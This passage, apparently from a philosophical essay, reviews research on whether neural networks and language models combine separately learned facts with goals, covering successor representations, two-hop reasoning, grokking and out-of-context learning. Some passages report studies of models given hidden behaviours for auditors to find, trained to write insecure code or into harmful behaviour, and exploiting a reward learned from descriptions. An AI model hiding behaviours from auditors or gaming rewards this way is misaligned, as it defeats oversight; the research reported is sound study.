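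### Questions that separated a network's variables

In *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020) had already shown that different questions can separate a network's variables, though with some extra help. One part of their network, the encoder, received observations of a physical system and passed a few variables to several decoders, each of which answered a different kind of question.

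In one case, the system consisted of two particles with different masses and electric charges. The encoder received recordings of how each particle moved after a collision and near a reference charge. Two decoders had to find the angle at which to hit a particle so that it would fly into a hole under gravity. That angle depends on the particle's mass but not its charge. The remaining two had to roll a particle into a hole while the other particle's charge pushed or pulled it. After training, the encoder produced one variable for each mass and a third that roughly matched the product of the two charges.

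When one encoder observed both particles, the network stored only the product of their charges. The third prediction would lead us to expect this, because the force between the particles depends on that product and no question required either charge alone. Charges of 2 and 3 have the same product as charges of 1 and 6, so the stored product could not be used to predict how either particle would behave near some other charge. But when Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues kept the same questions and used two encoders, each observing only one particle, the two charges appeared as separate variables, because neither encoder had enough information to calculate the product. Which facts become separately usable therefore depends on what the producer can observe as well as on what its consumers need.

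Training also encouraged the network to separate variables by penalizing each one that reached a decoder. If the encoder had mixed the two masses together, a decoder that needed only one mass would have had to receive two variables, and the penalty would have been higher. So the study shows that different questions separate variables when communication is penalized, but it doesn't show that the questions are enough without the penalty. The later experiments on sorting tasks had no such penalty, so they are better evidence for the second prediction.

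In another case, three agents searched a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 positions, each for a reward whose location depended on only two of the three coordinates. The encoder had to supply the information the decoders needed to predict the trained agents' moves, and it produced one variable for each coordinate. The reward was always at position 6 on two axes and at 11 on the third. The encoder's coding of the axes reflected this difference, so the variables were not neutral records of position. Although there were three agents, each axis had only one target, so the first prediction gives no reason to expect the encoder to separate position from goal.

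### New rewards and new routes

Some learners pass only the first half of the test. A well-known example uses the *successor representation*, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits to Peter Dayan. For each place, the learner stores how often it expects to visit every other place if it starts there and behaves as usual, with later visits counting for less. To find the value of a place, the learner multiplies each stored number by the reward at the place visited and adds up the results.

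*Reward Bases* gives this as *V* = *Mr*, where *r* lists the rewards, *V* lists the values and *M* contains the expected visits. If *T* contains the probabilities of moving from one place to another in one step, then *M* = *I* + *γT* + *γ*²*T*² + …, where *I* counts the current visit and *γ* is the discount per step.

Suppose a building has two doors. The north door leads to a blue corridor and then to a café with a reward of 8. The south door leads to a green corridor and then to a shop with a reward of 4. If each step halves the weight of a visit, the café, two steps from the north door, counts as a quarter of a visit, so the north door is worth 2. The south door is worth 1, so the learner chooses the north door.

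Suppose the rewards swap, and the learner finds this out by starting in the corridors. It changes two entries in its list of rewards, and the values of the doors change at once, although it has not been back to either. Now suppose the rewards stay put, but builders swap the far ends of the corridors, so that the blue one leads to the shop. The learner again finds out by starting in the corridors, and corrects the expected visits for the corridors. But its entry for the north door still predicts a visit to the café until it walks in from that door again. A learner that stores single steps would not have this problem, because it works out the whole route afresh.

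| Situation | Value of north door | Value of south door | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 2 | 1 | North |
| Rewards swapped, successor representation | 1 | 2 | South |
| Routes swapped, successor representation | 2 | 1 | North (a mistake) |
| Routes swapped, single steps stored | 1 | 2 | South |

The successor representation separates facts from goals, because the same expected visits can be used with any set of rewards. By Millikan's standard, the learner makes a simple practical inference, with the café as the middle term between the expected visit and the reward. But it cannot revise one fact and carry the change over to everything that depends on it, because it has compressed "the north door leads to the blue corridor" and "the blue corridor leads to the café" into one prediction and can no longer separate them.

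The learner can fail even the first half of the test, because the visits it expects depend on its habits. If it always walks past a storeroom in the blue corridor, it expects no visits there, so a reward of 100 in the storeroom would add nothing to the value of the north door. The learner can use its facts for new goals only as long as its old habits lead to the places that matter for those goals.

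This limits what we can learn from devaluation experiments with rats. A rat that relied on a successor representation would also press a lever less after learning that sucrose was disgusting, because only the reward would have changed. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, such a learner should respond at once to a changed outcome if the sequence leading to it is well practised, but not if that sequence has recently changed. Devaluing the outcome tests only the first prediction. To test the second, experimenters would also have to alter a later step in the sequence while keeping the rat away from the earlier steps.

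Researchers have tested people on both kinds of change. In the version that *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes, participants see two sequences of three items, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the third items swapped, and say which starting item they now prefer. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people had difficulty adjusting when the transitions changed. They described this as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

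People who have difficulty with the second half of the test still have separate beliefs and desires, if anything does, so the same difficulty cannot show that a learner lacks them. The learner may have relied on a stored summary because working through the steps takes longer. A network that fails after a change of route could also have the individual steps available but not be using them. To rule that out, researchers would have to ask it about each step directly, then see whether it could combine the answers when a task required it.

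## Whether language models can combine facts learned separately

Researchers have run this kind of check on language models, which are networks trained to predict how a text continues. They ask a model about each of two facts, then ask a question it can answer only by combining them.

Suppose a woman hears that Russ is married to Hay and, on another occasion, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. From these two facts, she can work out where Russ's spouse was born. If she also wants to give Russ's spouse a picture of that city, she can work out that she needs a picture of Showing. Only the second inference is practical, because it joins a fact to a goal.

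A model's success at combining facts is only indirect evidence about practical inference. It shows that the model can connect two representations through a shared term, such as Hay, as Millikan's mediate inference requires. But a model that only answers questions has one fixed task, so it doesn't need a separate representation of a goal.

### Two-hop questions

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented Russ, Hay and hundreds of other characters so that no model could have read about them. They wrote 693 pairs of facts, each giving one character's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. They then fine-tuned four models on these facts, which means they trained the models further after initial training on a huge amount of ordinary text.

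For 450 of the pairs, the training also included two-hop questions and answers, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to combine the facts. For the other 243, the training included only the separate facts, and the two-hop questions appeared only in the test.

Models that could write out their reasoning did well on the new questions. They wrote down who the spouse was and then where that person was born. Models that had to answer immediately did no better than chance, although they could answer questions about the separate facts almost perfectly.

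Writing down the middle step is not a good reason to deny that a model draws an inference, just as using paper is not a good reason to deny that a person does long division. The model's failure when it doesn't write the step down shows only that training stored each fact in a way that let the model answer a direct question about it, but did not make the fact available inside the network as a premise.

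The order in which the facts were stored doesn't seem to explain the models' failure. A language model works through its layers in order and can't retrieve Hay's birthplace until it has identified Hay, so it would fail if the birthplace were stored in an earlier layer than the marriage. But if facts were stored in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and the models would have got about half the answers right. Balesni and colleagues also forced the marriages into the earlier layers of one model and the birthplaces into the later ones, and it still failed.

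The models did better than chance when both facts were in the prompt or had always appeared together in the same training document. The result for shared documents is weak evidence of inference, because a model could have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing.

A model that combines an invented fact with a real one gives better evidence that it can combine facts learned separately. Balesni and colleagues taught a model facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. The model knew over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. It immediately answered about 20 per cent of the questions that required both, or roughly a third of those for which it knew both facts.

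Newer models do much better with real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The questions combine facts that people rarely mention together, so the models probably had not memorised the answers. The table shows how often three models answered correctly without writing anything first.

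| Model | Two facts to join | Three facts to join |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance with four facts. For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers carry no information about the answer but let the model do more computation before answering, and they raised Gemini's score on two facts from 46 to 60 per cent. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because Greenblatt could not switch off its written reasoning completely and may have missed some of it.

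Language models can therefore combine facts internally, at least when they learned them from ordinary text. Balesni and colleagues mention that each spouse in their data appeared in only one two-hop question. This may have kept the models from learning a general method, which would help explain why the invented facts were so much harder to combine.

### How a network joins two facts, layer by layer

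Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied that possibility in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using small networks that they trained from scratch. Their imaginary world had 2,000 entities, each with 20 facts that linked it to other entities. They trained an eight-layer network on all 40,000 facts. For 95 per cent of these, which I will call practised facts, the training also included many two-hop conclusions drawn from them. The other 5 per cent were isolated facts, which appeared in training only on their own.

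The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then it correctly answered at most 9.2 per cent of new two-hop questions about practised facts. After about 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them correctly, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. It still scored zero on questions about isolated facts after 2 million steps.

To find out why, Wang, Yue and colleagues translated the network's internal states into the words they most resembled, and replaced single states to see whether the answer changed. The network's facts were abstract symbols, but the case of Russ and Hay shows what they found:

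1. The lower layers, up to layer 5, use "Russ" and "spouse" to retrieve Hay.
2. Meanwhile, they pass "birthplace" up to layer 5 without acting on it.
3. The upper layers, from 5 to 8, use "Hay" and "birthplace" to retrieve Showing.

The upper layers therefore need their own copy of the fact that Hay was born in Showing. The copy in the lower layers is enough to answer a direct question about Hay, but the computation has already passed those layers by the time it identifies Russ's spouse. Training puts a copy of a fact in the upper layers only if some two-hop question requires it there, and no training question required an isolated fact there.

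Chaining facts helps the network for the same reason that a combiner helped the animal with ten landmarks. In one experiment, there were 7.2 two-hop conclusions for each practised fact, or about 274,000 in all. A network that memorised the conclusions would have to store them on top of the 40,000 facts, whereas one that chains facts needs to store at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Training also penalised large connection strengths, which favours the solution that stores less. With 18 conclusions per fact, the network answered 96.7 per cent of new questions before it had finished fitting its training data.

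The network had no difficulty comparing two people's ages using isolated facts. It can look up both ages at once in the lower layers, because neither depends on the other, and then compare them in the upper layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. So the network failed the two-hop task because it had to use the result of one lookup to make another, not simply because it had to use two facts.

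Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, confirmed this by pairing an isolated fact with a practised one. Their network could answer when the birthplace was the practised fact, but not when the marriage was. This is what one would expect if the upper layers lacked a copy of the birthplace.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the network's internal representation of Hay as Russ's spouse with its representation of Hay from another fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later it usually didn't, and the network's accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. Such an interchangeable representation is close to what Millikan means by a unicept. To use Hay as a middle term, the network has to represent her the same way however it arrived at her.

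But recognising Hay is not enough if the network can't then look up facts about Hay. Zhang and colleagues solved this by making the upper and lower layers share their connections and running the text through them twice. The network could then use the same stored facts on both passes, and it answered every kind of two-hop question, including those about isolated facts.

This affects the prediction that facts no trained goal uses will stay unusable unless training has rewarded that kind of reuse. Rewarding the reuse of some facts helped the looped network use other facts as a second step, but it did not help the ordinary network do so. How far the benefit extends to other facts therefore depends both on what training rewards and on whether the network can apply its method of retrieval to its own results.

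The details are uncertain. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a network follows the same path for practised facts before and after grokking, so extended training may fit memorised facts into an existing path instead of building a new one. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) casts doubt on whether larger models, such as Llama 3, work through the steps in such a neat order.

But the limit on new facts also appears in ordinary language. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some people, the training text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. With the best mixture of texts, a model correctly answered 76 per cent of new questions that required combining two facts about these people.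 For people who appeared only in separate biographies, it correctly answered 1 per cent of such questions, although it correctly answered 82 per cent of the single-fact questions about them.

The form of the combined facts also mattered. Sentences that always named the friend did not help by themselves, but sentences that left the name out raised accuracy to 54 per cent. Only the sentences without the name gave the model practice in working out who the friend was.

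These results suggest why large models do better with real facts. Ordinary text mentions a well-known person or element in many contexts, and some of these may give a model the practice that Karmim and colleagues had to supply deliberately, though the results don't show whether they do.

### Information that had no use during training

The facts about isolated people had at least one use, since the models had to answer direct questions about them. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks can later use information that is irrelevant to their current training task, as Tolman's rats used what they had learned about a maze before it contained food.

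One experiment trained a network on 4,096 codebooks, each of which assigned a code symbol to each of 40 ordinary symbols, and on messages encoded with them. Some codebook entries never appeared in a message. After training, the network could recite these entries from memory, and it could encode with them when the codebook was in its input. But it almost always failed when it had to encode with them from memory.

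So the network had stored the entries and could recite them, but it could not use them for encoding, even though it had encoded many messages with other entries. This supports the prediction about unused facts more directly than the two-hop experiments do, because encoding a symbol does not require finding another fact first.

A similar failure occurs when a question reverses a fact. A network that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but often not "Who taught Aristotle?", unless the original sentence is in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents to find objects in mazes. Each maze contained 20 objects, five of which were never targets in training. The agents passed these five many times but were much worse at finding them than at finding the others.

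When Lampinen and colleagues gave the network the relevant training episode again, along with some irrelevant ones, it did very well on the codes and the reversed facts. It also got better at finding the unused objects, though it still often failed. The researchers chose the relevant episode themselves, so the experiment shows how useful that episode is but not how a network could find it.

To make good use of a retrieved episode, the network also needed training on texts in which information near the beginning was useful later on. Without such texts, it got only about 12 per cent of the reversed facts and 6 per cent of the unused code entries right. So training can reward a general skill of using available information, and this skill then extends to facts that were useless when the network first processed them. A stored episode and this skill work together much as the animal's records of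 positions work with its mechanism for combining them.

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models improved at mathematics and at operating computer interfaces during a period of training without rewards. Models that began receiving rewards after this period ended up performing better than models rewarded throughout. This resembles Tolman's result, but it concerns general improvement at a task. It does not show that the models stored a particular fact when it was useless to them and later found a use for it.

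### From descriptions to behaviour

Answering questions and encoding messages do not require a model to choose between goals. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, came closer to practical inference by testing whether a model would act on a description. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin's answers. In the test, a model had to reply as Pangolin to a question in English, and the prompt did not mention German.

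Repeating a single description 300 times made no clear difference. After fine-tuning on 300 different paraphrases, the largest model performed the right task 17 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent. When the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so that the model had to combine two facts before acting, the best score was 9 per cent.

These are old models, and training on descriptions has since become a standard method. *AuditBench* (2026) generated 40,000 documents describing each behaviour to give models hidden behaviours for auditors to find. The question is what a model learns from such training.

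The model may make a practical inference, combining the goal of replying as Pangolin, which the prompt sets, with what it has learned about how Pangolin replies. Or training may produce a single state that makes the model both say that Pangolin answers in German and answer in German when it sees the name. Such a state would resemble an intention, which on Millikan's account both describes an action and directs it.

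Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as the largest, but they improved much less at acting on them. This counts against the view that a single state does both jobs, because we would then expect the two abilities to develop together. However, small models are also worse at these tasks when the instructions are in the prompt, so they may have lacked the skill to carry out the description rather than a connection between the description and the behaviour.

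It is also unclear whether replying as Pangolin counts as acting on a goal. These models had learned only to predict text, so for them what Pangolin would write is a factual question, and a reply in German answers it. The experiment may therefore show only that the models combined facts and gave the answer by writing in German instead of stating that Pangolin would.

In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues added something more like a goal. They rewarded models for writing film reviews, with up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, although the prompt did not mention German. After 500 steps, models trained on documents about Pangolin wrote in German 88 per cent of the time. Models trained on the same documents except the ones about Pangolin never found the larger reward.

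The models did not need to infer that German would earn more points. If the description made them slightly more likely to answer in German when the prompt named Pangolin, the large reward would reinforce that response. Afterwards, they tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. By then the response no longer depended on the fact that had led to it, much as a rat's habit no longer depends on the value of the food.

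Recent work gives some reason to think that descriptions do more than trigger behaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites evidence that training generalises better when documents connect a behaviour to the values behind it, and that examples explaining why a response is appropriate work better than examples of the response alone. If descriptions were simple triggers, adding reasons would not help. But the reasons may help only by making clear which behaviour the examples illustrate.

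### From behaviour to descriptions

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported an effect in the opposite direction. They trained models to consistently choose either risky or safe options, without labelling any option as risky. When asked about themselves, the models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code likewise described their code as insecure.

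Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that the main effect of the fine-tuning was to add one fixed pattern of activity, called a vector, to the model's internal state. When they added such a vector to a model that had not been fine-tuned, it both made the risky choices and described itself as risky. This explanation is simpler than one in which the model notices how it tends to choose and infers that it likes risk.

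In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this for several behaviours, including steering a conversation so that the other person says a particular word. The table shows how often the models' descriptions of themselves matched their training.

| Trained behaviour | Fine-tuning one layer | Adding one vector |
|---|---|---|
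| Making risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 87% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 66% | 66% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | 56% | 61% |

The vectors for risk and for insecure code were unrelated, and neither worked well for the other behaviour, so the models had not acquired a general ability to observe themselves.

A single vector that produces both the choice and the description looks like a state that directs and describes at once. But on Millikan's theory, why training preserved the vector also matters. The fine-tuning rewarded risky choices and never rewarded accurate descriptions, so the descriptions may be a side effect, like the thumping of the heart. The case that describing is also a function of the vector is stronger if, as Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest, the vector activates a representation of risk that the model already had. During training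 on ordinary text, that representation could have helped the model predict both what reckless people do and what they say about themselves.

The vector may only make the model more likely to produce words about risk, without describing the model itself. One test question called for a single word, "risk" or "safety", so this effect alone would have produced the expected answer. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that the vector for safe choices was associated with words such as "cautious" and "lowering". A useful control would be to ask the model about somebody else's preferences. If it also answered that a cautious accountant loves risk, this would show that the vector had not made the model describe itself.

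Other evidence is harder to explain in this way. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different features of the options. The models could report the weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. A general push towards one concept would not enable a model to report how much weight it gives each of several features.

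*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which small models quickly learned to make the right choices but only a model with 32 billion parameters learned to report the preferences faithfully. It began to do so late in training, after its choices were already good, and the change seems to have depended on the preferences becoming available in earlier layers. As with the missing birthplace in the two-hop experiments, the network had the information but at first could not use it for a second purpose.

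This model is a mild exception to the prediction about unused facts, because nobody had rewarded it for reporting the preferences. But its earlier training on ordinary text had given it a lot of practice at describing what people prefer.

Models' descriptions of themselves are not consistently accurate. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models trained into harmful behaviour called themselves more harmful, and stopped doing so after further training corrected the behaviour. But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.09 across 25 models between how the models described traits such as caution in themselves and how people rated their behaviour. The two results are compatible if strong training can change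 behaviour and self-description together, while the ordinary differences between models in behaviour and in self-description have separate causes.

### Keeping the fact and changing the goal

Researchers could adapt the hospital robot test to find out whether a model can use a description as a fact. Suppose a model has learned only from descriptions that Pangolin answers in German. They could ask it to choose an interpreter for an English speaker talking to Pangolin, or to write a reply that nobody would mistake for Pangolin's. A general tendency to write in German would help the model imitate Pangolin but would spoil the reply meant to be different. If the model succeeds at all these tasks, and its answers all change when it learns that Pangolin has switched to French, it is combining one fact with several goals.

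A model that passed such a test would still depend on someone to point out that Pangolin matters. *LatentGym* (2026) describes a series of guessing games in which the hidden number was always one of the same three. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often began each new game by halving the range instead of trying the numbers that had come up earlier. They did this mostly when nobody had told them there was a pattern. Combining the earlier answers with the goal of guessing quickly is easy, so the hard part seems to be noticing that the earlier games are relevant.
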